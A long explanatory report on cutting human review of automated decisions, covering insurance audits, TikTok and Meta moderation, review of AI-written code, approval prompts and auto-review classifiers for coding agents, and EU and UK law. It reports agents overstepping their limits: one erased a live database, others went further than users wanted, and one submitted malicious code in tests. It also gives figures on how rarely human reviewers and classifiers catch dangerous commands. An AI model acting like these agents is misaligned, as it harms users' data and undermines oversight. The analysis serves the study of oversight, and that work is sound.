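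Before looking at the results, the insurer should write down the largest loss of accuracy it would accept. Medical researchers call this a non-inferiority margin. MASAI's margin was 20 percent more interval cancers, PRAIM's was 10 percent fewer cancers found, and the Stockholm study's was 15 percent fewer. The AI passes only if the whole range of plausible results stays within the margin. In MASAI, the rate of interval cancers with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The AI passed because the top of that range was just below the limit of 1.20. A trial half the size with the same rates would probably have failed.

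Setting the margin means deciding how much harm to accept in return for less work. In MASAI, a 20 percent increase in interval cancers would have meant about 19 more among 53,000 women. Because a percentage makes it easy to forget the people affected, whoever sets the margin should convert it into a number of people.

A strict margin also requires many cases. Suppose the insurer's current process gets 2 percent of claims wrong, and the insurer will accept up to 2.5 percent. If the new process is equally accurate, the insurer needs about 12,300 claims under each process to have an 80 percent chance of showing that the new one is within the margin. If it will accept up to 3 percent, it needs about 3,100 under each. Someone has to establish the correct decision for each claim. The insurer usually needs fewer claims if both processes decide the same ones, which may be one reason the Stockholm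 study could be smaller than MASAI.

If the AI passes, the insurer should reduce review only for the lowest-risk claims, such as small luggage claims where the AI's confidence is high. Medical claims should keep full review, as the scans that scored 10 did in MASAI. The insurer can reduce review for the next group after several months of good audit results.

### How many cases to audit

Once people stop reading a group of cases, only a random audit can show how many errors the AI makes in it. Suppose an auditor checks *n* cases and finds no errors. If the true error rate were *p*, the chance of this would be (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest error rate still plausible at 95 percent confidence is the one that makes this chance 5 percent:

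(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

For 300 cases, *p* is about 1 percent, and for 3,000 cases it is about 0.1 percent. Dividing 3 by the number of cases gives a good approximation, so making the limit ten times lower takes about ten times as many cases. If the auditor finds one error in 300 cases, the limit rises to about 1.6 percent. To bring it back to 1 percent, the auditor would have to check about 475 cases in total and find no other errors.

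The insurer's AI settles 7,000 claims a month, so an error limit of 1 percent still allows 70 wrong decisions. To get the limit down to 0.1 percent in a single month, the insurer would have to audit 3,000 claims, which would use up much of the time it had saved. Audits of this size cannot rule out very rare errors. Radiologists in MASAI found about 0.2 cancers per 1,000 scans that scored 1 to 7. Showing that an AI missed no more than that would take 15,000 scans without a miss.

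The calculation also assumes that auditors notice every error. If they catch only 40 percent, finding no errors in 300 cases shows only that the true error rate is below about 2.5 percent. Auditors should therefore work more slowly and carefully than ordinary reviewers, without seeing the AI's answer.

A result for all claims also does not apply to each kind of claim. Only 200 of the 7,000 claims are medical, so a random sample of 300 would include about nine. If the insurer wants a limit of 1 percent for medical claims, it has to check nearly all of them, so it may as well keep reviewing them.

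### When to bring full review back

The insurer should decide in advance which results would make it restore full review. Otherwise, managers who have already spent the savings will explain away a bad month. Lång and colleagues used their limit of three cancers per 1,000. They also watched the overall recall rate throughout the trial, because a fall below the clinic's usual 2.1 percent could have meant radiologists were missing cancers.

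The insurer's AI gets about 1.5 percent of delay and luggage claims wrong, so a monthly audit of 300 should find four or five errors. The insurer might decide to bring back full review of those claims if an audit finds ten or more. If the error rate hasn't changed, an audit would find that many by chance in fewer than one month in fifty. If the rate jumps to 5 percent, the first audit has about a 93 percent chance of finding ten or more. If it rises only to 3 percent, the chance is about 41 percent each month, so the insurer should also look at the total for the last three months.

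The insurer should return to full review, without waiting for an audit, when the AI is updated to a new version, at least until it has run that version on recent claims without acting on its output. A single very costly mistake may also be reason to return to full review.

Restoring review requires people who can still do it. In MASAI, the same radiologists read scans for both groups, so the programme could have gone back to double reading quickly. An insurer that dismisses its reviewers as soon as it reduces review can't restore it quickly, even if its plan calls for that. It should keep them working on audits, appeals and harder claims until the new arrangement has passed several audits. It doesn't need to immediately replace reviewers who leave during that time.

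### Where the truth never comes out

In both fields, people can check later whether a decision was right. A biopsy shows whether a recalled woman has cancer, and many missed cancers turn up within two years. Lawyers can read the documents that the software set aside. They may disagree about whether a document is relevant, but they have the same text that the software processed.

Many decisions about people offer no such check. An employer never finds out how well a rejected applicant would have done the job. A lender learns which of its borrowers failed to repay, but not which of the applicants it refused would have repaid. If it reduced human review and monitored only the default rate, it could miss the AI becoming much too strict, because refusing more applicants would lower that rate.

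Appeals reveal only the wrongful refusals that someone contests. A lender can learn more by approving a small random share of the applicants its AI would refuse and seeing who repays. An employer could hardly do the same with job applicants, and a child protection agency can't leave children in danger to test its system.

These organisations can still have two experienced people decide a random sample of cases without seeing the AI's answer. That measures whether the AI agrees with careful people, who may share its biases, so the organisations must also compare outcomes between groups. Even with both checks, they may find mistakes too late to prevent harm. A company can still produce a missing document next month, but a family that wrongly lost its housing benefit may have been evicted by the time an auditor finds the mistake. When a wrong refusal could do that kind of harm, a person should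 keep reading every refusal before it takes effect, and the organisation can look at reviewing fewer approvals instead.

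## Human review in content moderation and AI development

Breast screening programmes measured what they would miss before they reduced human reading of mammograms. Social media companies, software firms and AI laboratories are cutting human review faster, and much of the evidence on the effects comes from companies that benefit from the cuts.

### Moderators and risk reviewers at TikTok and Meta

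Large platforms usually moderate posts in three stages. Software scores each new post and removes those it rates as very likely to break the rules. Human moderators review posts with middling scores and posts that users report, so a harmful post with a low score and no reports never reaches a moderator. Users can then appeal the removal of their posts, and the EU's Digital Services Act doesn't let platforms decide these appeals by automated means alone.

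A TikTok moderator in Berlin, quoted in the advocacy magazine ZNetwork, argued that AI doesn't understand enough context to catch videos that glorify eating disorders by combining thin bodies with weight-loss tips. Her claim is an opinion, and she had a job to defend. But people who watch these videos may be looking for them, so the platform can't count on user reports to find what the software misses.

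In 2025 TikTok planned to close its trust and safety department in Berlin. The plan would cut 150 jobs there and 15 in the live-streaming division, out of 400 in the city, according to Eurofound (2025), an EU agency that studies working conditions. TikTok wanted to make its work more efficient by giving these tasks to AI or outside contractors. Workers held a first one-day strike on 23 July (Desmarais, 2025). The trade union ver.di argued in its strike statement, published in The Left Berlin's *TikTok refuses to take responsibility* (2025), that the contractors' staff had significantly worse working conditions. Workers went on strike again for four days in September, seeking three years' severance pay and longer notice periods (Lomax, *Germany's TikTok moderators laid off for AI demand compensation*, 2025). ver.di accused TikTok of blocking negotiations on both.

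About 400 TikTok moderators in London lost their jobs before Christmas 2025, according to TechRepublic's *TikTok Faces Legal Action in UK as Dismissed Staff Allege ‘Union Busting’* (2026). The redundancy process had begun a week before a planned vote on forming a union, and some of the moderators brought a claim for unfair dismissal and breach of trade union law. A union official told Workplace Journal (2025) that TikTok had publicised its growing UK workforce in early summer, then closed and outsourced almost the whole London team by August. He called it reckless to endanger public safety to stop a union. In a legal letter seen by The Independent, the moderators asked for reinstatement and lost pay. TikTok called their claims "baseless".

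TikTok's Berlin plan sent some moderation work to contractors, and the union says the same happened in London. The job cuts therefore don't show that AI had made human moderators unnecessary. Any measure of how much human review TikTok gave up would also have to count the contractors' hours.

Meta announced a similar change on 19 March 2026. According to The Star's *Meta to reduce role of outside content moderators in favour of AI* (2026), the company will use tools built on large language models across its apps and rely less on outside moderation firms. Meta claims that the tools are better at spotting scams, celebrity impersonation and sexual solicitation, and "consistently perform better" than its current methods. EMARKETER's *Meta leans on AI to police content at scale* adds that people will still handle account appeals and reports to law enforcement, while AI takes over work such as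 the repetitive review of graphic content. Sparing people that work is a benefit, which an employer can include in the value formula by counting harm to moderators as part of the cost of a review.

Meta's existing methods combine older software with human moderators, so its comparison doesn't show that the new tools are better than a person with time to look at the post. Appeal statistics can't show this either. Suppose a platform removes 100,000 posts, users appeal 3,000 of the removals, and reviewers restore 1,200 posts. Forty percent of the appeals succeed, but if the reviewers are right, this shows only that at least 1.2 percent of removals were wrong. The other 97,000 removals could include very few mistakes or many. Appeals against removals also don't reveal the harmful posts that the software left up.

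An outside auditor could measure both kinds of error by running blind checks on random samples of removed and remaining posts. Without such an audit, readers cannot tell from Meta's claim of better performance or ver.di's warnings whether users are safer.

Meta has also automated some reviews of its own products. Teams of people used to assess whether a new feature might violate users' privacy, harm children or spread misleading content. *Meta plans to replace humans with AI* (Allyn and Bond, 2025) reported, based on internal documents, that Meta would soon automate up to 90 percent of these assessments. According to The Decoder's *Meta plans to automate 90% of its internal risk and data protection*, product teams fill in a questionnaire and the AI assesses the risk from their answers. Meta replied that it would automate only low-risk decisions, and that products in the EU would keep a separate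 review process.

Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, Rob Sherman, complained of "unfortunate mischaracterizations" and denied that the changes were about replacing human reviews, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. In a later post, described in PYMNTS's *Meta Deploys AI to Accelerate and Enhance Risk Review During Product Development*, Meta wrote that AI strengthens human judgment by filling in documentation, finding the requirements that apply to a product and helping teams scan proposals.

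The two accounts may be compatible. If 90 percent of assessments are low-risk, Meta could automate all of those and keep people for the rest. Safety would then depend on sorting the assessments correctly. A product team that hasn't thought about how teenagers will use a feature may describe it as harmless in the questionnaire, and no reviewer will look at it. Meta could measure how often this happens by having people redo a random sample of the "low-risk" assessments and question the product teams directly.

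### AI-written code

Software companies usually review code before they use it. A developer submits a change as a "pull request", and a colleague reads it and comments, asks for corrections or approves it. The team then merges the change into the product and can revert (undo) it if it causes trouble.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied this process at a mid-sized software company. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The researchers analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026. Active developers averaged 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. By then, the company labelled about 90 percent of pull requests as AI-authored.

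AI may not explain the whole increase. When He and colleagues compared developers with others in the same month, their main estimate of the gain from AI was 1.46 times the earlier output. They consider the exact gain uncertain because developers chose when and how much to use AI.

The company's number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times what it had been, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times. Human review became less common, and AI took over much of the work.

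| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without a comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

Because there were so many more pull requests, the number that no person reviewed rose about ninefold. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. These figures suggest that reviewers had little attention to spare for the extra work. They don't measure the share of problems reviewers caught, since a reviewer can read carefully and approve without comment.

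Reviewers didn't treat AI-authored code more leniently than other code. When He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, those labelled as AI-authored were just as likely as the others to get a human review. They also drew about 9 percent more comments and took about 20 percent longer from first review to merging. Code got less review on average because there was more code of both kinds to review.

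Yet the usual signs of quality hardly changed. The team merged 85 percent of pull requests, down from 91 percent, and the share that were reverts fell slightly. Developers were no more likely to follow an AI-authored change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues reasonably take these results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they don't show that human review still works as well as before.

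A team reverts a bad change only if the reviewer misses the problem and someone notices it later. If *d* is the share of changes with a serious defect, *h* the catch rate and *q* the share of missed defects that someone later notices and reverts, then roughly

revert rate = *d* × (1 − *h*) × *q*

Suppose 4 percent of changes have a serious defect, reviewers catch half of them, and developers later notice and revert half of the rest. The revert rate is 1 percent, and another 1 percent of changes leave a defect in the product. Now suppose reviewers catch only 20 percent of the defects. Developers notice and revert only 31 percent of the rest, because they have twice as many changes to look after and know less about code they didn't write. The revert rate is still 1 percent, but 2.2 percent of changes now leave a defect in the product.

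The rate may also have stayed flat because AI reviewers caught what people no longer looked for, or because the code improved. But the rate alone can't show whether either happened or reviewers are missing more defects. The total number of reverts can also grow while the rate stays flat. The researchers estimate that reverts per developer rose by a factor of 1.4 while pull requests rose by a factor of 1.8. The rate also excludes security flaws that nobody has found and code that works today but will be hard to change next year. The company could seed errors to measure directly whether its human and AI reviewers still catch defects.

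*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that open-source projects, which often accept code from outsiders, closed most AI-assisted pull requests without explicit review. Contributors who didn't own the code they were changing got their AI-assisted work approved faster and with less scrutiny than core members did. This is worrying because people unfamiliar with the code are more likely to misunderstand it.

Human reviewers can find problems that automated tests miss. In *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database*, Nolan (2026) describes a study by the evaluation organisation METR, which found that human reviewers would have rejected half of the AI solutions that passed a prominent coding test. She also quotes an anonymous Amazon engineer who says that colleagues rely on AI so much that they have essentially stopped reviewing code, though one person's account can't show how common this is across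 such a large company.

Amazon added a human check after an outage in December 2025. Engineers had let the company's Kiro coding tool make changes before the outage, according to a Financial Times report that Nolan cites, but Amazon attributed the outage to user error. The Stack reports that the outage affected one cloud service, AWS Cost Explorer, and that Amazon then introduced "mandatory peer review for production access", meaning access to the live systems that customers use. Amazon didn't specify who counts as a peer, or whether the rule covers access by an AI agent.

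A second, more widely reported example is doubtful. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* relayed a Financial Times report that, after outages at Amazon's online shop, junior and mid-level engineers needed a senior colleague's approval for AI-assisted changes. Amazon says the reports of new approval requirements are false. It also says that none of the outages involved AI-written code and only one involved an AI tool. In that one, an engineer followed wrong advice that the tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. But Fortune (2026) cites the Financial Times as reporting that an internal document first listed AI-assisted changes as a factor in a pattern of incidents, and that someone deleted the reference before a meeting.

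Even by Amazon's account, reviewing AI-written code would not have prevented the wiki mistake, because no such code was involved. To prevent it, someone who knew the system would have had to question the engineer's action beforehand.

### Agents that ask for permission

A coding agent can run commands on the user's computer as well as write code. Nolan reports that an engineer, Alexey Grigorev, let Anthropic's agent, Claude Code, update a website. Because of a mistake in the set-up of his new laptop, the agent misidentified what was safe to delete and erased a live database with years of course data. He recovered the data with help from Amazon's support staff, and later wrote that he had removed safety checks by letting the agent make the changes from start to finish.

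Approval prompts are supposed to prevent this. Before the agent runs a command or changes a file, it shows the user the proposed action, which the user allows or refuses. In theory, a person reviews every risky action, but a long task can produce hundreds of prompts.

Claude Code users accept nearly all permission prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) put the share at 93 percent, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) put it at 97 percent. Many users also avoid the prompts. About half of command-line users had created a rule that automatically allows some commands, and most of these rules were broad enough to let almost anything run. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks.

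Measuring users' catch rate, the share of harmful commands they reject, would show whether they are careless. A 97 percent approval rate doesn't show this by itself, because most of the commands are harmless. For comparison, OpenAI's automatic reviewer for its coding agent, Codex, approves about 99 percent of the requests it checks.

Anthropic measured how often 1,053 paid testers refused a dangerous command. The testers worked on coding tasks in a test environment, and partway through each session the researchers replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what for. They refused the command 143 times, or 13.6 percent of the time. An automatic classifier, a program that judges whether an action is safe, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent. Testers caught about 17 percent of dangerous commands early in a session but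 about 5 percent after fifty or more prompts.

The overlap between the two matters more for deciding whether to keep the person. The classifier allowed 116 dangerous commands, and the testers stopped only six of those. Having a person review everything the classifier approved would have raised the catch rate from 89.0 to 89.6 percent. Adding a human reviewer to a machine one helps very little when the human is this inattentive.

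The testers probably did worse than they would at work. They had no code of their own to lose, and they saw one dangerous command among many harmless ones. Anthropic also sells the product that did better. In a separate analysis, Anthropic looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of these, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 percent of those with automatic approval. But Anthropic used a model to grade the harm, and users had chosen their own mode, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment.

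Users pay more attention when they review a plan than when they review a single command. They reject 39 percent of the plans Claude Code shows them, though some of these rejections will reflect taste rather than errors. A plan is easier to judge because it shows what the agent is trying to do, and because users see far fewer plans than commands.

Anthropic made automatic approval, which it calls auto mode, the default for new sessions on several of its paid plans from 14 August 2026. The agent can read files and edit those in its project without a check. A classifier reviews riskier actions and is meant to block those that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. After a block, the agent usually looks for a safer approach or asks the user. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, the agent goes back to asking for approval.

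OpenAI introduced a similar arrangement in April. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with 10,000 actions by agents inside the company. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox, a restricted area where the agent can work without asking for permission. A separate AI agent reviewed the other 720, approved 713 and refused seven. The refused agent found a safer way to continue in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three. Under manual approval, all 720 actions would have interrupted someone.

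In both systems, the safest actions need no approval, and the AI reviewer decides on the riskier ones that used to go to a person. The user still makes some decisions. For example, according to OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation, Codex's requests to operate an app on the user's computer still go to the user.

Neither company claims that its reviewer is reliable enough for everything. Trębacz and colleagues warn users not to treat theirs as a guarantee of security. In March, Anthropic tested its classifier on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than the user wanted, and the classifier missed 17 percent of them. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be about 9 to 30 percent. Anthropic acknowledged that the classifier could make things worse for someone who carefully approves every action, and that it doesn't replace careful human review of high-stakes systems. In August,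 Anthropic still recommended that users check major changes to live systems themselves.

An engineer interviewed for Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* said he uses auto mode for all his coding and checks on the agent only when he needs to. When the agent reviews a colleague's pull request on his behalf, he switches out of auto mode and reads each comment before it is posted. He can fix his own code later, but his colleague would read a bad comment before he could correct it.

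### Inside the AI laboratories

AI laboratories use these agents to build their own systems. Anthropic told Nolan that AI generated between 70 and 90 percent of its code. This self-reported figure measures code written, not decisions made. OpenAI describes a project in which engineers explained a task to Codex, which wrote the code, opened a pull request and reviewed its own changes. When Codex failed, the engineers identified what tools or information it lacked and provided them. They had largely moved from checking each result to designing the conditions the agent worked in.

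AI also does some of the safety work. Trębacz and colleagues report that most of OpenAI's own use of the Codex desktop app now runs with the automatic reviewer. Anthropic uses auto mode by default for Claude Code internally. It reports that its classifier stopped an agent from deleting training jobs running on hundreds of specialised chips. When the company studied flagged sessions, it used a model to grade the harm. People still wrote the rules that the automatic reviewers apply, chose the tests and decided that the results were good enough to release the systems.

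These people make few decisions, but each one affects thousands of later actions. If they set a rule too loosely, the classifier will let the same kind of mistake through every time, and a user who has stopped reading the prompts won't correct it. The laboratories should therefore give these decisions at least as much independent review as they used to give individual code changes.

Over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully needed human intervention, according to the company's own count, which Help Net Security reported in September 2026. The figure excludes failed tasks, so it doesn't show how often people intervened without success. Some interventions may also have been clarifications rather than corrections. Even so, a laboratory that removed people from such tasks could expect fewer of them to succeed. People outside the laboratories also provide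 a check. In July 2026, an open-source maintainer rejected malicious code that an agent had submitted during tests by the UK AI Security Institute.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) offers evidence that doesn't depend on the companies' own accounts. It examines pull requests from 224 organisations, including 179 prominent AI developers. By the end of the study period, 17 percent of pull requests contained traceable signs that AI had written code. People other than the author had reviewed about 80 percent of the pull requests without such signs, the same share as in early 2024. The share reviewed was typically about 8 percentage points lower for pull requests with these signs.

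That gap disappears when the analysis weights the results by contributor, so it may reflect the habits of a few very active people. Review was much rarer for "fleet operators", contributors who run many agents. Their review rate fell below 30 percent, or to about 40 percent in repositories that were active throughout. But it was only about 50 percent in early 2024, before AI agents were in use, so the agents can explain only part of the difference. Reviewers also wrote fewer comments per thousand lines of code. Together with the results of He and colleagues, this suggests that review weakens most where people produce far more than their colleagues can read.

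### Which reviews are worth a person's time

The four kinds of work differ in how errors are found, whether anyone can undo them, and how long a person needs for each case. The times in the table are rough estimates.

| | How errors come to light | Whether anyone can undo them | Human time per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content moderation | Authors notice wrongful removals, but harmful posts may go unreported | The platform can restore a post, but viewers can't unsee one | Seconds to minutes |
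| AI-written code | Crashes appear quickly, security flaws perhaps years later | The team can usually revert the change, but can't take back leaked data | Minutes to hours |
| Actions by agents | Users notice a deleted file, but may not notice a leaked one | A backup restores deleted files, but nothing recalls a sent message | Seconds |
| Research and safety work in AI laboratories | A wrong conclusion can look like a sound one | The team can repeat an experiment, but may already have built on the result | Hours to days |

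When errors are easy to see and undo, an organisation can let the software act and correct its mistakes afterwards. For example, nobody needs to check a test website for spelling mistakes before it is updated. Other errors are easy to undo but hard to see, such as many wrongful removals that nobody appeals. Having people approve every case is then too expensive, and it is better to have them audit a random sample.

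The case for keeping a human reviewer is strongest when an error would be hard to notice and hard to undo, and the reviewer has the time and knowledge to judge the decision. Examples include releasing customer data to an outside company and deciding whether a safety test was adequate. A flawed test produces reassuring results, and everyone who relies on them will make the same mistake.

Short review times are a warning sign. A user who spent ten seconds on each of the 720 requests in OpenAI's illustration would take two hours. If all seven requests that the AI reviewer refused were dangerous, and the user were as inattentive as Anthropic's testers, he would stop about one of them. In the same two hours, he could read the plan for 20 minutes before the agent started and then study 20 actions for five minutes each. Those could include the three where the agent stopped to ask and a random sample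 of those the AI reviewer approved.

Moderation is harder to rearrange in this way, because the cases that most need judgment don't always take long. The Berlin moderator said she immediately recognised a video that glorified eating disorders. She knew the language and how such videos work, and a platform loses that knowledge when it dismisses the team, however quickly its software improves. It could keep a smaller group of moderators for each language to examine doubtful posts and random samples of posts the software left up. The number it needs would then depend on how many harmful posts the moderators find in those samples.

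## Whether European and UK law requires a human decision

The law may require an organisation to keep a human review even if the organisation finds that it isn't worth a person's time. In Europe, this depends mainly on four laws. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts important decisions about people made without genuine human involvement. The AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, and the Digital Services Act requires qualified staff to supervise decisions on users' complaints. The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since loosened the rule on automated decisions.

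### How Article 22 of the GDPR works

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. According to *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, a commentary by the law firm Bristows, the EU's highest court treats the article as a prohibition in principle. An organisation can therefore break it even if nobody invokes the right.

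Article 22 covers "solely" automated decisions, but nominal human review, such as routinely approving what the system recommends, probably doesn't take a decision outside it, according to National Law Review's *Automated Decision-Making*. The test also applies to each decision separately. The travel insurer's AI settles 7,000 of every 10,000 claims alone, so those 7,000 decisions are solely automated even if people carefully decide the other 3,000.

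PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) explains that the article applies because of the consequence for a person, whatever the technology. A simple formula that turns people down for loans can fall under it, just as AI can.

A decision has a legal effect if it changes someone's rights, as when an authority refuses a benefit. Similarly significant effects include losing income, being unable to get credit or insurance, and missing out on a job. Choosing which advertisement someone sees is usually not significant enough to count. The article also covers favourable decisions.

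The three exceptions allow an organisation to make a solely automated decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it and protects the person's interests, or if the person has given explicit consent. European regulators interpret "necessary" strictly and ask whether the organisation could achieve the same goal less intrusively. A lender that has had a person approve every loan for years would find it hard to argue that it could not. Consent is also doubtful if refusing it means going without the loan.

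An organisation that relies on contract or consent must at least let people obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. The Information Commissioner's Office, which regulates data protection in the UK, quotes European guidance that the human review should include a "thorough assessment of all the relevant data", including anything the person has added. The reviewer must also be able to change the decision.

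This review takes place only when someone asks for it, so it can require far fewer staff than reviewing every refusal. Suppose Marta's employer, the small-loan lender, refuses 3,000 applications a month. Considering each refusal properly for ten minutes would take 500 hours, or about three full-time reviewers. If an exception applies and 5 percent of the refused applicants ask for human intervention, spending half an hour on each request would take 75 hours. But applicants who don't ask aren't necessarily content with the decision. PPC Land cites a survey by the Dutch data protection authority in which nearly two in five residents did not know they had this right.

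A further restriction allows an organisation to base a solely automated decision on sensitive data, such as health records, only with the person's explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest. The organisation must protect the person's interests in either case. The travel insurer's AI settles about 200 medical claims a month on its own and gets 12 percent of them wrong. That error rate is already a good reason to pass these claims to a person, and in the EU the insurer may also have a legal reason to do so.

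### The proposal to change Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. According to PPC Land, its version of Article 22 would replace the individual right with a list of conditions under which organisations may automate decisions. An organisation could meet these conditions even if a person could have made the decision. Marta's lender would then no longer have to explain why she couldn't keep deciding the applications.

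EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, criticised the proposal for moving away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reports that a draft of the member states' first compromise text left the change out, which suggests they had doubts too. The GDPR part of the package was still before the Council and the European Parliament on 16 July 2026, according to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus is going on summer break. Your rights are not* (2026). In October, Rijo's *Explaining automated decision-making* (2026) still described Article 22 as a restriction on decisions without meaningful human involvement. An organisation planning its review layer should therefore work from the existing text.

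### When a score counts as the decision

Many organisations buy a score from another company and have their own staff make the final decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) considered this arrangement in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), which lawyers usually call SCHUFA, after the German credit agency involved.

A bank refused someone a loan because of a SCHUFA score. The applicant asked SCHUFA to explain the logic behind the score and to delete data, according to Thomas Helbing's *CJEU, judgment of 7 December 2023, C-634/21, SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)*. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and that the bank made the decision.

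The court relied mainly on the fact that a low score led the bank to refuse the loan "in almost all cases", according to the passages in Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*. The court also saw a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant could not use Article 22 against the agency, and the bank would usually be unable to explain how the agency had calculated the score. The court therefore held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to make, carry out or end a contract.

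An organisation can't avoid Article 22 just by putting an employee between the score and the customer. The ruling also affects companies that sell scores, because a score can itself count as a decision if its buyers rely heavily on it.

The court set no percentage at which reliance on a score counts as strong. A loan officer may agree with nearly every low score because the scores are good, or because she never questions them. Hiding the score from her in some cases can help show which is true. Suppose loan officers consider 200 low-scoring applicants, and the bank hides the score for a random half. If they approve 30 of the 100 applicants whose scores are hidden and three of the other 100, seeing the score leads them to refuse about nine in ten of the applicants they would otherwise have approved. If they approve three in each group, they probably reach the same conclusions without the score.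 SCHUFA doesn't prescribe this test, so a good result would be useful evidence but not a guaranteed defence.

A German bank's lending process can contain both automated and human decisions. *The Human in the Loop in automated credit lending* (2025), from the Berlin research institute HIIG, describes a traffic light system. Green means the bank approves the loan, red means it refuses, and yellow sends the application to a risk analyst, who makes the final decision. Front-desk staff talk to every applicant and can see the scores, but have no authority to decide clear cases. A refusal on red is therefore probably solely automated, even if the applicant spent an hour with an adviser. One adviser described parents on parental leave whose mortgage had seemed impossible until a caseworker told him to process it manually. HIIG found that staff do this only in exceptional cases. The bank would have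 a better argument that people control the outcome if staff could do it for anyone with a good reason.

Later decisions have mostly followed SCHUFA. In a 2025 case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the CJEU confirmed that calculating a credit score can be an automated decision, even though a mobile phone company might be seen as making the final decision (NYU's *Explaining Credit Scores*). The court also rejected an Austrian rule that generally let companies withhold trade secrets from people who ask for an explanation. According to heise online's *ECJ*, a company that claims secrecy must instead give the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much to disclose.

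PPC Land lists three more decisions. In September 2025 the Austrian data protection authority found that automated credit scoring indicators breached Article 22. In November a German administrative court ordered SCHUFA to explain individual scores. In August 2026 a Berlin court upheld an order against a solar company that ran automated credit checks before visiting customers' homes. The main limit on the SCHUFA judgment is that it applies only when a lender draws strongly on the score. A lender that treats the score as one factor among several and often departs from it does not meet that test.

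### When reviewers are only symbolic

SCHUFA concerned how far people relied on a score. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal examined the reviewers themselves in April 2023, when it ruled on drivers' cases against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola.

Uber had closed the accounts of drivers in the UK and Portugal whom it suspected of fraud. It argued that a specialist team in Kraków had examined the evidence, and a lower court had accepted this. The appeal court noted that nobody had spoken to the drivers in person and that Uber had not explained what qualifications or knowledge the team had. It concluded that human involvement in some of the dismissals was little more than symbolic, so Article 22 applied.

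The Ola judgment concerned how the company distributed work. Its software scored drivers on the probability of fraud and built profiles of their earnings. The court ordered Ola to explain how it used these scores and profiles in automated decisions about work and fares. Software can significantly affect a driver's income without dismissing anyone, and a person is even less likely to review each of these smaller decisions than a dismissal.

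Uber had to prove that its human review was genuine, and showing that it had a review team was not enough. The District Court of Amsterdam ordered Uber to pay the drivers €584,000 for failing to provide the explanation it had required, as Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Netherlands* reports. A further €4,000 accrued for each day of delay. Uber again argued that human teams had reviewed the decisions, and that explaining more would reveal trade secrets.

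In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824.99 million for automatically deactivating drivers between 2018 and 2022. *Automated decisions* (2026), from CNIL, the French regulator that received the original complaint, reports that the Dutch authority found a "complete absence of human intervention". Uber's software had temporarily deactivated drivers suspected of fraud, and had temporarily or permanently deactivated drivers with low customer ratings.

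Uber disputes this and says it will appeal. The company claims that it never automated permanent deactivations and that low ratings led to the deactivation of only 126 drivers in Europe in 2021, according to CNA's *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. The first claim should be easy to check if Uber has records of who reviewed those cases and what they considered.

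Even if Uber is right about permanent deactivations, its defence wouldn't cover the temporary ones. Drivers can't earn money through the platform while their accounts are blocked, and the regulator considered that effect significant. If a company suspends people automatically and has someone review the case a week later, the review comes too late. The fine doesn't show how much human review would have been enough, though, because the regulator found none. The 2023 judgment is more useful to an organisation that has reviewers and wants to know whether their involvement is enough.

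### What the AI Act requires of overseers

The AI Act divides responsibility for human oversight between two parties. Article 14 requires the provider, usually the company that develops a high-risk system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Article 26 requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to assign people to oversee it.

Under Article 14, the overseers must be able to:

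- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions or behaves unexpectedly
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene or bring the system safely to a stop.

Under Article 26, these people must also have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and keep any logs it controls for at least six months. The provider therefore can't leave safety entirely to the deployer's staff, and the deployer must make sure those staff are competent to use even a well-designed override button.

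These duties apply in proportion to the risk, and they don't generally require a person to approve each output. The clearest exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in camera footage, where two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although some police and border uses are exempt. A lender could satisfy Article 14 with staff who monitor the system and can stop it, but still break Article 22 of the GDPR because nobody considered the individual refusals.

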